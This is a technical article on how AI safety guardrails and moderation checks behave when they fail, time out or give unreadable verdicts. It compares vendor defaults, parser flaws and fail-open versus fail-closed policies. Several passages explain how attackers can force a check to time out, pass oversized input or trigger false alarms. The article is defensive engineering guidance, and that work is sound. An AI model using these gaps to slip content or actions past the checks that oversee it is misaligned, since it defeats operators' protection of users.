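How an operator sets up Model Armor may affect what protection remains during an outage. An operator can name a Model Armor template in each request or set a minimum level of protection for the whole project. The platform ignores its own built-in safety filters when a request names a template, but under the project-wide setting it can run them alongside Model Armor and apply the stricter result. An operator who uses that setting and also configures the built-in filters should therefore still have one working check if Model Armor fails. Google Cloud doesn't specify whether the built-in filters take over when a request names a template and the platform skips Model Armor.

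*Testing Google Cloud Model Armor*, a guide from the testing-tool maker Promptfoo, concludes that an answer without a block signal doesn't prove that screening ran. It recommends turning on Google's logging service and counting skipped or failed checks separately from clean ones.

Copilot Studio, Microsoft's product for building AI agents, can ask an outside security service to approve each tool call before the agent makes it. According to Microsoft's announcement of the feature, the service has only one second to respond, and if it misses that limit, the agent continues as if the service had approved the call. If the service used a guard model that writes 500 tokens of reasoning at 160 tokens per second, each verdict would take about three seconds, so every verdict would arrive too late and every tool call would go ahead.

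Administrators can choose to block the query instead, according to preliminary documentation from Microsoft. However, a note later on the same page says the tool runs if no decision arrives within one second, and doesn't mention the blocking option. An administrator who selects blocking would be wise to test it with a deliberately slow service. Copilot Studio also skips the outside service for agents of the older "classic" type.

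If a check fails to run in OpenAI's Guardrails library, the default "Fail-Safe Mode" returns `tripwire_triggered=False`, the same value as for a harmless message. OpenAI gives an invalid model name as an example. A misspelt name would make the check fail on every message until somebody noticed and corrected it. Developers can set `raise_guardrail_errors=True` to make the library raise an error instead.

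NeuralTrust, a security company, sells a gateway called TrustGate whose defaults differ between checks. NeuralTrust's *Guardrails* explains that the company's own check, TrustGuard, lets requests through after a timeout, a connection error or an unsuccessful response. It also lets them through if nobody has configured the service's address, another fault that can last indefinitely. When the gateway uses OpenAI's or Azure's moderation service in enforcement mode, it fails closed. NeuralTrust recommends TrustGuard as the main check, so customers who follow that advice get the more permissive default.

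Redpanda's gateway rejects a request if it can't complete an evaluation, according to *How Guardrails Work*. Its checks run on Amazon Bedrock, even when the protected model comes from another company. A Bedrock outage could therefore stop a chatbot whose model runs on OpenAI's servers and is working normally.

Google's customer-service agents have a guardrail that uses a language model to decide whether an input is unsafe. Its `FailOpen` setting controls what happens if that model returns an error, and the default is to block. According to Google Cloud, if the developer supplies a custom policy, the guardrail ignores this setting and uses the one in the policy.

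| Product | Failure | Default | What the application gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Azure content filter | Down or too slow | Continue | A normal response with an error object |
| Gemini platform with Model Armor | Unreachable, unavailable in the region or internal error | Continue | A response with no block signal |
| Copilot Studio with an outside service | No decision within one second | Continue | The tool call goes ahead |
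| OpenAI Guardrails | Check fails to run | Continue | `tripwire_triggered=False` |
| TrustGate with TrustGuard | Timeout, connection error or missing address | Continue | The request goes through |
| TrustGate with OpenAI moderation, enforcement mode | Any moderation error | Block | Error 502 |
| Redpanda gateway | Evaluation not completed | Block | A rejected request |
| Google customer-service agents | Language model error | Block | A triggered guardrail |

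These defaults all come from documentation, and none of the vendors publishes figures on how often they apply. The same checking service can have different defaults depending on how it is used. OpenAI's moderation service, for example, leaves the decision to the application when developers call it directly, but blocks requests after an error when it runs inside TrustGate.

### Results that record whether the check ran

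A checking service can distinguish "no violation" from "not checked" by reporting whether the check ran separately from what it found. Mend, a software security company, does this in its guardrail library. When a check fails to run, the result contains both `enforcement_triggered=False` and `execution_failed=True`, according to Mend's *Error handling*. By default, the library still continues after such a failure, so the extra field helps only if the application reads it.

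Model Armor returns a more detailed result. Google Cloud's *SanitizationResult* describes one field for matches, with two values, and another for execution, with three. The execution field is `SUCCESS` if every filter ran, `PARTIAL` if some did not and `FAILURE` if none did. Together they give these verdicts:

| Match field | Execution field | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| `MATCH_FOUND` | `SUCCESS` or `PARTIAL` | Violation |
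| `NO_MATCH_FOUND` | `SUCCESS` | No violation |
| `NO_MATCH_FOUND` | `PARTIAL` or `FAILURE` | Not checked |

Google Cloud says `NO_MATCH_FOUND` means the "input passed all filters", which is misleading if a filter didn't run. The match field has no third value for failed filters, so it shows `NO_MATCH_FOUND` even when every filter fails. A developer who reads only that explanation could easily ignore the execution field.

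Each filter also has its own execution status. `EXECUTION_SKIPPED` can result from a server error, a permission problem or a text that is too long. Retrying may work after a server error, but a text over the limit will fail every time, and an administrator has to fix a permission problem. The status doesn't show which problem occurred, so the application has to read the accompanying message.

A filter can also run successfully but return an incomplete list of findings. Model Armor's filter for sensitive data has a field called `findingsTruncated`, which indicates that the result may omit some findings. This can happen when the input is too large or the server reaches a resource limit. The verdict "violation" is still correct, but an application that masks only the listed phone numbers may leave others visible.

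Some gateways don't call a filter when there is nothing for it to check. When agentgateway uses Model Armor to check answers, it sends only the message text. If the model calls a tool without writing any text, the gateway doesn't call Model Armor, according to agentgateway. Model Armor's logs would then have no record of that answer, so the gateway has to keep one. Skipping the call is safer than sending an empty string and logging a pass, provided the application doesn't assume that a tool call it receives has been through the filter.

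### Result types that the program doesn't recognise

Moderation services add new filters over time, so a program written for the old ones has to handle results it doesn't recognize. Kong's Model Armor plugin, for instance, used to ignore such results and now blocks the request.

Google Cloud's documentation lists five filter names in its description of the overall result, but its definition of an individual result includes a sixth type, for virus scans. Code with a branch for each of the five listed names would have none for a virus result. If that code ignores unknown types, a message flagged only by the virus filter would pass.

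Reading the overall match field would avoid this problem, because any filter can set it to `MATCH_FOUND`. But that field doesn't show which filter matched, so applications that treat hate speech and viruses differently still need the individual results. They can record "not checked" when they find an unfamiliar type without a clear match, and alert a developer the first time that type appears.

### Categories that are always false

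Sometimes a check runs correctly but reports "false" for something it never measures. Inworld's moderation service returns results for 13 categories in the same format as OpenAI's, plus 12 from AILuminate, a safety benchmark. According to Inworld, its classifier can't distinguish six of the OpenAI categories and doesn't populate six of the AILuminate ones. These 12 of the 25 categories are therefore false for every message:

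| Group | Categories that are never true |
|---|---|
| OpenAI-compatible | Hate, threatening hate, threatening harassment, sexual content involving minors, self-harm intent, graphic violence |
| AILuminate | Hate, sex-related crimes, child sexual exploitation, indiscriminate weapons, defamation, specialised advice |

The classifier may still flag such content under another category. Inworld, for example, reports sexual content involving minors as sexual content and derives its harassment category from a broader signal for unethical acts. An application can therefore still block a hateful message if it uses the overall verdict, but not if it checks only the hate category.

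The matching format makes this mistake more likely. Suppose the shop has been using OpenAI's service and blocks any message with a hate score above 0.5. Inworld's endpoint for standalone text works with OpenAI's software library, so a developer can switch by changing the address and login details. After the switch, the shop's rule still runs without errors but can no longer block anything.

OpenAI's response format has a field that lists the input types each score covers. Inworld's version lists "text" for every category, including those its classifier never sets, so a program can't tell from the response which categories are supported. It needs its own list, taken from the documentation.

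A program written for OpenAI's service can also mishandle other Inworld fields. The category scores are always 0 or 1 because the classifier returns labels, not probabilities, so raising a threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 changes nothing. The overall flag is true only when the label is "unsafe". For content labelled "controversial", individual categories can be true while the flag is false.

Inworld's `refusal` field has the same ambiguity as the unused categories. It shows whether the assistant declined a request only when the checked conversation ends with the assistant's message. Otherwise it is always `false`, and the value has no meaning. If the shop calculated its refusal rate from all messages, half of which came from customers, the result would be half the true rate for the assistant's answers.

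Returning null for an unmeasured category would prevent these errors, but it could break programs that expect true or false. To stay compatible, a vendor could instead add a separate list of the categories its classifier supports. Existing programs would ignore the list, and new ones could use it to mark the rest as "not measured".

### Reading a guard model's text answer

The rules for turning a generative guard's text into a decision differ from model to model. *DARWIN* (2026), a paper on testing guard models, lists the rules it used for six models. It looked for "safe" or "unsafe" from Llama Guard 3, a score of "yes" (unsafe) or "no" from Granite Guardian, and a short code for the type of risk from YuFeng-XGuard. The published rules don't cover an answer that fits none of the expected forms.

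Even a valid label can lead to different decisions. *RePolicy* counted Qwen3Guard's middle label, "Controversial", as unsafe. *Safety Context Injection* (Xu, Chang and colleagues, 2026) let messages with that label through but added a safety report to the protected model's prompt. *DARWIN* lists only "Safe" and "Unsafe" for the same family of models, perhaps because it used its own prompt.

Xu and colleagues' method also shows how an unreadable answer can let a request through without anyone intending it. Their code extracts the label with a regular expression, a pattern that describes the text to look for. The published algorithm refuses the request if the label is "Unsafe" and otherwise forwards it with the report, so it also forwards the request when the pattern finds no label. The actual software may handle this case separately, but a developer who copied the algorithm would create a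 check that fails open on unreadable answers.

NVIDIA's NeMo Guardrails toolkit includes a simple parser that searches for keywords. According to NVIDIA's *Content Safety*, an answer that includes "safe" or "no" counts as safe, and one that includes "unsafe" or "yes" counts as unsafe. Here is how those rules apply to a few invented answers:

| Guard's answer | Keywords | Result under the published rules |
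|---|---|---|
| unsafe | "unsafe", which also contains "safe" | Correct only if the code compares whole words or tests for "unsafe" first |
| This is not safe. | "safe" | Safe, although the answer means the opposite |
| Yes, you can return it. The kettle is safe to post. | "yes" and "safe" | The rules conflict |
| I can't assess this message. | None | No rule applies |

A guard trained to write one word will rarely produce the last three answers, so the parser may work well in practice. A general chat model told to act as a guard is more likely to write whole sentences. Changing the question can also reverse every verdict. In NVIDIA's fact-checking feature, "yes" means the answer is supported, so the toolkit inverts the parser's result. *nemoguardrails.llm.output_parsers* warns developers to update the logic if they reuse the parser with another prompt.

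The toolkit handles some unreadable answers more cautiously. A helper function for one of NVIDIA's reasoning guards returns "harmful" if it can't find the expected field. This fails closed, but it records an unreadable answer as a violation. If an update to the guard changed the field's name, every customer message the shop checked with it would be recorded as harmful.

### Answers that reach the length limit

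When a reasoning guard runs out of tokens before it writes a verdict, NeMo Guardrails logs a warning and passes an empty answer to the parser, which typically treats it as unsafe. The toolkit allows 1,024 tokens by default, and NVIDIA's example for a reasoning guard raises this to 2,048.

When a check returns no usable verdict, the outcome depends on the parser. In the earlier experiment with a 16-token limit, a parser that scored empty answers as 0 would have passed every prompt, while one that treated them as unsafe would have blocked every prompt, including the harmless half. Neither result would have come from a verdict from the guard. In both cases, the field that gives the reason an answer ended would show that it hit the token limit, so a pipeline can check that field for "length" before it reads the text.

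A short token limit can also cut off a structured answer. In an example from NVIDIA, the prompt asks a guard to return only JSON, and the software limits its output to 50 tokens. The JSON contains safety ratings for the user's message and the model's answer, then a list of violated categories. A safe verdict omits the list and easily fits. If a message violates many categories, the guard could reach the limit before it writes the closing bracket, which would make the JSON invalid even though it already contains the word "unsafe".

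If the pipeline treats invalid JSON as clean, cutting off the check's answer would tend to let the worst messages through. The simplest fix is to raise the limit on the answer's length. A parser can also accept an "unsafe" rating from an incomplete answer, since the missing categories wouldn't change it. An incomplete answer that starts with "safe" needs more caution, because the rating of the model's reply may be missing.

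### Guards that answer the message

A guard model can also write fluent text that contains no verdict. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (November 2025), Young tested ten guard models on 1,445 prompts. Two of them sometimes produced the requested content instead of classifying the request. Nemotron-Safety-8B did this in 13.6% of its responses and Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B in 11.1%.

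These figures are rough because Young found the responses with an automated search for long, conversational text and checked only a sample by hand. Many of the harmful prompts were written to get around safety measures, so ordinary customers' messages would probably cause the problem less often. Young suggests that both models fell back on their original training as general assistants, but didn't test this explanation.

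The wording of the guard's instructions may also matter. Young compared seven prompt templates on five models, including Nemotron but not this version of Granite. Between 13% and 21% of Nemotron's outputs contained no classification the software could read.

When a guard gives no usable verdict, the more common danger is that the parser finds no verdict at all, or finds the word "safe" somewhere in a friendly reply. Young argues that a guard which writes harmful content can itself become a means of attack, but this requires the application to display the guard's output, and most pipelines read the verdict and discard the rest.

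Young's results also allow an estimate of how much the treatment of unreadable answers matters. One part of the paper reports how often Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B classified prompts correctly, and another reports how often it made a clear mistake. These don't add up to 100%, and the remainder presumably consists of answers with no readable verdict:

| Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B | Harmful prompts | Harmless prompts |
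|---|---|---|
| Classified as harmful | 49.9% | 25.7% |
| Classified as harmless | 12.5% | 65.7% |
| No readable verdict (remainder) | 37.6% | 8.6% |

If that interpretation is right, a pipeline that passes prompts when the guard's answer is unreadable would stop about half of the harmful ones, and a pipeline that blocks those prompts would stop 87.5%. Blocking them would also raise the share of harmless prompts stopped from 25.7% to 34.3%. A benchmark that counts every unreadable answer as an error doesn't show how much the guard's results depend on this choice in the parser, so published results are more useful when they give the unreadable share separately.

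### Pattern matching, constrained output and label probabilities

Pattern matching, one of three main ways to get a decision from a generative guard, works with any guard because it needs only the guard's text output. Its reliability depends on how strict the pattern is. A strict rule accepts an answer only if the whole text, apart from surrounding spaces, is exactly "safe" or "unsafe", and records everything else as "not checked". This rule would have recorded the misspelt "unsafe" in the *SafeStart* experiment as "not checked". Strict matching leaves more answers without a verdict, but developers can see which ones.

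Constrained output prevents the guard from writing anything except a valid answer. Before each token, the software works out which tokens could continue a permitted answer and sets the probability of all the others to zero. This removes almost all formatting errors, although a length limit can still cut off a long answer. Asking for JSON in the prompt, as in NVIDIA's 50-token example, doesn't restrict the output in this way.

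But constrained output can also hide a guard's failure to classify the message. Allowing a guard to write only Yes or No rescales the probabilities of those two answers to total 100%, however small they were, as does the formula that *RePolicy* used for ShieldGemma. Given the garbled input from the first section, the constrained guard will probably write "No", meaning no violation. Without the constraint, it would almost certainly have written something else, and a strict parser would have recorded "not checked".

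Reading the label probabilities directly avoids the formatting problem too, and it can reveal this failure if the software keeps one more number:

label total = P(Yes) + P(No)

Here P(Yes) and P(No) are the guard's probabilities for the two labels before any constraint. Their sum, the label total, is 0.1% for the garbled input. For an ordinary message, a well-trained guard should put nearly all the probability on the two labels. A pipeline could record "not checked" whenever the total is below a threshold, say 50%, chosen after measuring typical values on its own traffic. The total should include variants such as lower-case "yes", which are often separate tokens. With a reasoning guard, the software has to read the probabilities where the verdict begins, after the reasoning.

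| Method | What happens when the guard fails to classify | What the developer needs |
|---|---|---|
| Loose pattern matching | A stray keyword can decide the verdict | The guard's text |
| Strict pattern matching | The pipeline can record "not checked" | The guard's text |
| Constrained output | The software forces a valid label | Control over how the guard generates text |
| Label probabilities alone | The more likely label wins, however unlikely both are | Access to token probabilities |
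| Label probabilities with a minimum total | The pipeline can record "not checked" | Access to token probabilities |

A low label total (the combined probability of the allowed labels) shows only that the guard has stopped following its format. A guard can put 99% of the probability on "No" and still be wrong, for example when it has read only part of the message. A developer can constrain the output and still use the label total, but the software must report the probabilities from before the constraint, because afterward they always add up to 100%.

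## Choosing what to do with unchecked content

Once a pipeline records "not checked" as a separate outcome, its operators have to decide whether to let that content through or block it. There are good arguments for both, and the better choice depends largely on why the check failed.

### The case for failing closed

Penserai's *LLM Guardrails* argues that an operator who installs a check has already decided that content needs checking, and so would expect the gateway to block an action if the check doesn't run. The argument concerns Acteon, a gateway that carries out automated actions such as sending messages. Acteon used to fail open by default, allowing the action, and now fails closed. API7 made the same change in version 0.11.0 of its gateway AISIX, according to *Guardrail Behavior*.

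A stronger argument for failing closed is that people notice the fault sooner. Suppose a service handles 10 million requests a day, 0.5% of them break its policy, and somebody misspells the guard model's name in the settings, so every check fails. If the service fails open, 50,000 violations a day go through unchecked until somebody notices, which could take weeks because the chatbot appears to work normally. If it fails closed, the chatbot stops and customers complain within minutes. The outage blocks about 417,000 requests if an engineer takes an hour to fix the name. Saltzer and Schroeder defended fail-safe defaults on the same grounds.

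Some harms are also permanent. A customer can resend a blocked question, but a shop may be unable to recover a payment its AI agent made.

### The case for failing open

Most content that a check fails to read is harmless, so blocking it mainly affects people who did nothing wrong. Some may urgently need an answer, such as a patient asking a health service about two medicines.

Failing closed also means the chatbot is unavailable whenever the check is. If the chatbot and the check each work 99.9% of the time and fail independently, both work 99.8% of the time, and the chatbot's expected downtime rises from about 8.8 hours a year to 17.5. Check Point's *Setup Behavior Upon Failure* describes a web firewall that fails open by default so that heavy load or errors don't interrupt traffic.

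The check misses some violations even when it returns a verdict. If it catches 90% of violations, it misses about 5,000 a day on the service with 10 million requests. If it also fails to return a verdict on 0.1% of requests, failing open adds about 45 missed violations a day, and the protected model may refuse some of those requests.

Penserai accepts failing open where a missed action would do more harm than a security bypass, for example when the check is only advisory and the process is internal. It recommends recording the reason in the configuration so a later operator knows the choice was deliberate.

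### Putting numbers on the choice

At a failure rate of 0.1%, 10,000 of the service's requests get no verdict each day. If 0.5% of those break the policy, failing open lets through 50 violations, while failing closed stops them but also blocks 9,950 harmless requests. If the check wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless requests it does read, it already blocks about 9,940 a day, so failing closed would roughly double the number of harmless requests blocked.

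Failing closed does less harm overall when

H / B > (1 − v) / v

where H is the average harm from letting one violation through, B is the average harm from blocking one harmless request, and v is the share of unchecked content that breaks the policy. With v at 0.5%, the right-hand side is 199. A shop may well decide that one insult reaching its chatbot does less harm than turning away 199 customers. It would probably decide differently for an agent that can issue refunds.

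Nobody can measure H and B precisely, but the formula shows which estimates matter. B depends on how the failures are spread over time. If they are scattered, most blocked customers can retry successfully, but if they all come from one outage, retrying doesn't help until the check recovers.

### When senders can cause the missing verdict

This calculation assumes that unchecked content breaks the policy as often as everything else does. That is reasonable if the check fails at random. It is wrong if people who want to get a violation past the check can make it fail, because their messages then make up a larger share of the unchecked content:

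| Violations sent this way per day | All unchecked requests | Share that break the policy | Harmless requests blocked per violation stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10,000 | 0.5% | 199 |
| 1,000 | 11,000 | 9.5% | 9.5 |
| 10,000 | 20,000 | 50.2% | 1.0 |

On a service with 10 million requests a day, 1,000 deliberate violations are 0.01% of traffic but reduce the ratio from 199 to less than 10.

The violation rate also depends on the default. When the system fails closed, senders gain nothing by deliberately making the check fail, so few will try. An operator who measures the rate under that policy may find it low, conclude that failing open is safe, and then see the rate rise after the switch.

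Even without deliberate misuse, checks may fail more often on long documents, voice messages or particular languages, and violations may be more or less common in such content than elsewhere. An operator can estimate the violation rate by having people review a random sample of unchecked content. Five violations in a sample of 1,000 would suggest a rate of 0.5%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.2% to 1.2%. The break-even ratio could then be anywhere from about 85 to 600.

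### Failing closed as a way to deny service

The main objection to failing closed is that anyone who can disable the check can also disable the service. *From Shield to Target* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with an agent that carried out ten tasks on a shopping website. In some runs, content on the site made the guard model extremely slow, and the check timed out after 30 seconds.

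| Condition | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| Normal operation | 5 of 10 |
| Slow guard, action allowed after 30 seconds | 6 of 10 |
| Slow guard, action blocked after 30 seconds | 3 of 10 |

When the system failed open, the agent submitted a payment that the guard had not reviewed. When it failed closed, it blocked 34 of the agent's 55 actions. Zhou and colleagues conclude that an attacker can exploit either policy. Ten tasks are too few to draw firm conclusions from the completion rates, but the unreviewed payment and the blocked actions show that both problems can occur.

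Other research concerns forced false alarms, in which an attacker makes a guard model flag harmless content. *LLM Safeguard is a Double-Edged Sword* (Zhang, Xiong and Mao, 2024) found that an attacker with full knowledge of Llama Guard 3 and access to a user's prompt template could make it reject more than 97% of that user's requests. *The Boy Who Cried Wolf* (Shi, Yin and colleagues, 2026) got similar results with images, succeeding about 70% to 86% of the time on four guard models. This work shows that attackers can turn checks against ordinary users, but it is weaker evidence against failing closed than it may seem. The guard model returns a wrong verdict rather than none, so the default for missing verdicts never applies.

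The harm from failing closed also depends on whose request the system blocks. If a sender makes the check fail only on their own message, nobody else loses service. Other people are affected when the failure comes from a web page or picture that they use innocently, or when everyone shares one overloaded check. In another of Zhou and colleagues' tests, a single slow check reduced the throughput of a group of agents by 23.3% and kept the other agents waiting for about two minutes. Limiting each sender's use of the check and giving different customers separate capacity would contain much of that damage.

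### What OWASP and MITRE advise

Security guidance mostly favours failing closed. OWASP, a non-profit, publishes a well-known list of the ten main web application security risks, and added "Mishandling of Exceptional Conditions" to the 2025 edition. Fastly quotes OWASP's description, which covers software that fails to prevent an unusual situation, fails to identify it, or responds badly afterwards. eSecurity Planet's *OWASP Top 10 2025 Released* gives the example of systems that fail open when they should deny access.

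Secure Code Warrior's *New Risk Category on the OWASP Top Ten* (2025) lists strict early validation of input, limits on how much any user can send, a general handler for errors that other code misses, and logs with alerts among the recommended precautions. If an error interrupts a transaction, failing closed also means undoing the steps already taken. Blocking the next tool call may therefore not be enough for the shop's agent. If the check fails after the agent has cancelled an order but before it can issue the refund, the customer is left without the kettle or the money.

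CWE-636, the entry on failing open in MITRE's catalogue of weaknesses, applies when a failure leaves a product in a state "less secure than other options that are available". Passing unchecked content is therefore harder to defend if the system could have used a backup check. MITRE recommends dividing a system so that a failure in one part doesn't affect the whole product, and using safe defaults wherever operators can configure the response to a failure.

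GCVE's *Not Failing Securely ('Failing Open')* listed 129 vulnerability records that referred to CWE-636 by August 2026, although at least one was a withdrawn duplicate. In a recent case, a user of the AI agent software OpenClaw could install an untrusted plugin despite a failed security scan. Cybersecurity Help's *#VU125256 Not Failing Securely ('Failing Open') in OpenClaw* (2026) rates the risk as low.

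OWASP's list and MITRE's catalogue are advisory and deal mainly with software security, where refusing an unknown request is usually right. That reasoning also applies well to an agent's payments and file changes, but it is less convincing for ordinary conversation because nearly every message from a stranger is harmless.

### Options between passing and blocking

**Retrying** is the simplest option. If the check fails independently on 0.1% of attempts, one retry reduces the daily number of unchecked requests from 10,000 to 10. But real failures often persist, such as when a text exceeds the inspection limit. Retries can also prolong an outage. If programs retry every request three times, a failing service gets four times its normal traffic, so they should wait longer after each attempt and stop after a few.

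**A simpler backup check** can be useful even if it is much less accurate. Suppose it catches 60% of violations and wrongly flags 2% of harmless content. For the 10,000 unchecked requests, the results would be:

| Response | Violations passed | Harmless requests blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Fail open | 50 | 0 |
| Use the backup check | 20 | 199 |
| Fail closed | 0 | 9,950 |

The backup needs to run on separate servers, or the same outage may disable both checks. It should also be a different kind of model, because the images that Shi and colleagues made to mislead one guard model worked on the others only 0.7% to 3.7% of the time. But a sender who can disable the main check faces only the weaker backup, so this option is less suitable where a single violation could do serious harm.

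**Delaying the content** works well for emails, reviews and forum posts, which can wait until the check recovers, but a live chat can usually wait only a few seconds. The operator also needs spare capacity to clear the queue. If the check can process 1.5 times the normal traffic, a one-hour outage leaves a backlog that takes two more hours to clear.

**Human review** is too expensive for the whole group. Reviewing 10,000 requests a day at one minute each would take 167 hours, or about 21 people working eight-hour shifts, and the reviewers would find one violation in every 200 messages. Human review makes more sense for a small number of consequential cases, such as a post that will reach a large audience.

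**Reducing what the system can do** limits the harm while still giving people some service. While the check is down, the shop's assistant could answer questions about opening hours from prewritten text but not generate new answers. An agent could keep browsing products but not pay for them, which would have prevented the unreviewed payment in Zhou and colleagues' test.

**Different rules by severity** are hard to apply to unchecked messages, because an unchecked message could belong to any category. Cloudflare's AI gateway lets customers choose whether to block or merely flag each category of harmful content. According to Cloudflare's *Usage considerations*, if the check is unavailable, the gateway blocks the request if at least one category is set to block, and lets it proceed if a category is set to flag. A customer who blocks one category and flags all the others would therefore have every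 request blocked during an outage. Operators can get around the problem by setting the rule according to what the request could do. For example, they can let an unchecked question to a shop assistant pass but block an unchecked bank transfer.

The cause of the failure is also useful, because the pipeline usually knows it even when it knows nothing about the content. Some products already let operators treat causes differently. Apache APISIX's *ai lakera guard* describes one setting for requests that the plugin doesn't check, which it can skip, pass with a warning or reject, and another for failures of the checking service. A reasonable set of rules might be:

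| Cause | First response | If that doesn't produce a verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Text over the limit | Split it | Reject it and state the limit |
| Malformed request | Reject it and describe the fault | Not needed |
| Brief network error | Retry once or twice | Treat it as an outage |
| Outage of the check | Use the backup check | Answer simple questions and block consequential actions |
| Unfamiliar result code | Record "not checked" and alert a developer | Treat it as an outage |

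Whatever rule the operator chooses, the error message should distinguish a failed check from a violation. MuleSoft's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails Policy* returns error 403 for a violation and 503 when the check fails and the operator has chosen to fail closed, so the application can display the right message.

### Rejecting what the check cannot read in full

An operator can avoid many of these decisions with a strict input contract, a published set of rules for the fields, encodings, file types and sizes the service accepts. The pipeline rejects anything else before the check runs. For example, AISIX returns an error if a prompt sent with an audio or image file isn't valid UTF-8. According to *Guardrail Behavior*, this happens whether the operator chose to fail open or closed, because the gateway rejects the request before any check starts.

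The contract works only if its size limit is no larger than the amount of text the check can read, including text it reads by splitting the input into windows. If a developer later raises the protected model's input limit, the contract should stay the same until the check can handle the extra text.

Amazon's web firewall, AWS WAF, is a useful comparison because operators can choose what each rule does with an oversized request. For some services it inspects only the first 8 KB of a request's body. For others, including a gateway for AI agents, it inspects 16 KB by default and up to 64 KB. If the firewall allows the request, the application receives all of it, including the part that the firewall did not inspect. AWS gives the example of a 9,000-byte body and a rule that looks for malicious code in the first 8,192 bytes:

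| Option | What the rule does | Effect if the rule blocks matches |
|---|---|---|
| Continue | Inspects the first 8,192 bytes | The last 808 bytes go uninspected |
| Match | Treats the request as a match without inspecting it | Blocks the request |
| No match | Treats the request as clean without inspecting it | Passes it to the next rule |

Some operators block everything by default and write rules that allow particular requests. In those rules, "Match" would let an oversized request through, so AWS recommends "No match" instead. Operators who use another company's rules may be unable to change this setting, but they can add their own rule that blocks oversized requests first.

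The AWS web console makes the operator choose one of the three options. If the operator configures the firewall another way, such as with a script, it defaults to "Continue", and part of a large request may then go uninspected without anyone having decided that it should. A content check could improve on this by requiring a choice however it is configured. It could also offer "split", since long messages are much more common in chat than in most web forms.

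### One parse for the check and the model

A strict contract doesn't help if the check and the protected model interpret an accepted request differently. Parsing once, the remedy for duplicate keys, also works for a whole request. The pipeline builds a single internal object that lists every message, image and tool call, and uses it for both the check and the model.

Developers can enforce this in code by making the function that calls the model accept only objects with a verdict attached. The verdict can include a cryptographic hash of the checked content, which the function recalculates before sending anything. If another component has changed the content since the check, the hashes won't match and the pipeline checks it again.

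AISIX applies much of this idea to streamed answers, which arrive as a series of small packages called frames. On two routes, when a check is holding an answer back, the gateway first identifies the frames it can read, so that the blocking and masking steps work on the same content. It removes complete frames it can't parse, although the blocking step still scans their text. On its chat completions route, AISIX rebuilds every piece of the answer from decoded data, so content it can't decode never reaches the customer. The drawback is that an answer may arrive with parts missing.

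Parsing content once can still leave some of it unchecked. On the two routes that hold frames, a frame can be valid JSON but contain an event type that AISIX doesn't recognise. The gateway finds no text in it to scan and passes it on unchanged. API7 chose this behaviour because rejecting such frames would break legitimate answers. A stricter gateway would keep a list of event types known to contain no text and record "not checked" for all others.

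### Verdicts that record how much was read

A verdict can also include the amount of content the check read. For the 10,000-token email thread and a check that reads only 512 tokens, the record might be:

```json
{
  "violation_found": false,
  "tokens_received": 10000,
  "tokens_read": 512,
  "parts_skipped": 0,
  "reason": "over inspection limit"
}
```

The pipeline then accepts a clean verdict only if the two token counts are equal and no parts were skipped. The count of tokens received has to come from a component that handles the text before anything shortens it. Otherwise, a check that gets a 512-token fragment would report that it had read all 512 tokens it received. Both counts must use the same tokenizer, unless the pipeline counts characters instead. Equal counts show only that the check received the whole text, and a guard model can still miss a short violation in a long text.

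Recording only failures is less reliable. When AISIX lets content through because a check failed, it stores a reason in the usage record. But *Guardrail Behavior* warns that an empty field doesn't prove the gateway scanned every byte. On some routes, AISIX replaces invalid bytes before scanning and doesn't record the loss. It also stores only the first reason, so a request that skipped two checks appears to have skipped one. If a request skips an input check and its answer is later blocked, the log shows a block even though the model received an unchecked prompt.

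Coverage records also make it easier to detect a failing check. Penserai recommends alerting on the number of errors rather than the share of requests blocked, because that share can stay level or fall while someone forces the check to time out. Its sample alert goes off above 0.1 errors per second. A service with 10 million requests a day and a 0.1% failure rate averages 0.116 errors per second, so the alert would be on almost constantly. The operator would need to base the threshold on the service's normal error rate.

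For systems that fail closed, the statistics should also separate errors from violations. AISIX counts both as "blocked" but adds a field for the type of error, according to *Guardrail Policy Behavior*.

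## Testing the boundaries systematically

Vendors' documentation leaves many boundary cases open, so operators have to test them. The examples below use an invented version of the shop's chatbot with three rules:

| Part | Rule |
|---|---|
| Text | The guard model reads 512 tokens at a time. The pipeline splits longer text into windows that start every 256 tokens. |
| Files | The pipeline accepts files of up to 4 MB and rejects larger ones with an error that states the limit. |
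| Time | The check has two seconds. After that, the pipeline records "not checked" and the customer gets a prewritten reply. |

The operator has to write these rules before the tests, because otherwise nobody can tell whether a result is right.

### Boundary values

An equivalence class is a group of inputs that the system should treat alike. For the shop's files, the classes are no file, an empty file, a readable file within the limit, a damaged file within the limit, and a file over the limit. One or two tests per class are usually enough, since a pipeline that reads one ordinary photo will probably read another.

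Mistakes are more common at the edges of a class. A programmer who writes "less than 512" instead of "at most 512" creates a fault that only a text of exactly 512 tokens reveals. Testers therefore try values on both sides of each limit, plus the extremes:

| Unit | Zero | One | Limit − 1 | Limit | Limit + 1 | Far above |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text, in tokens | 0 | 1 | 511 | 512 | 513 | 10,000 |
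| File, in bytes | 0 | 1 | 4,194,303 | 4,194,304 | 4,194,305 | 40,000,000 |
| Check's response time, in milliseconds | 0 | 1 | 1,999 | 2,000 | 2,001 | 60,000 |

For text, the tester can count the calls to the guard model. A text of 512 tokens needs one call, one of 513 needs two, and one of 10,000 needs 39. A program that drops an incomplete last window would make one call for 513 tokens and 38 for 10,000, so the model would not check the end of either text.

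Tests need to check how the system measures input size. If start and end markers take up two of the 512 tokens, a text of 511 tokens loses one. "4 MB" can mean 4,000,000 or 4,194,304 bytes, and testing with a file of 4,100,000 bytes shows which definition the code uses. Many interfaces send files as base64, an encoding that turns every three bytes into four characters. A gateway that applies the 4 MB limit to the encoded version would reject files larger than about 3 MB.

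A page of tracking numbers or emoji would reveal whether a program estimates tokens by counting every four characters as one. Timing on a real network varies too much to test the time limit with delays one millisecond apart, so the tester can use a simulated clock or settle for delays of 1.8 and 2.2 seconds.

### Combining factors pairwise

Some faults appear only when two conditions occur together. If each call to the guard model takes 60 milliseconds and the pipeline makes the calls one after another, a 10,000-token thread that requires 39 calls takes 2,340 milliseconds. Every thread of that length would time out, even though the pipeline passes a length test that uses a fast check and a speed test that uses a short message.

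Testing every combination quickly becomes impractical:

| Factor | Values | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Text length | 0, 1, 511, 512, 513 or 10,000 tokens | 6 |
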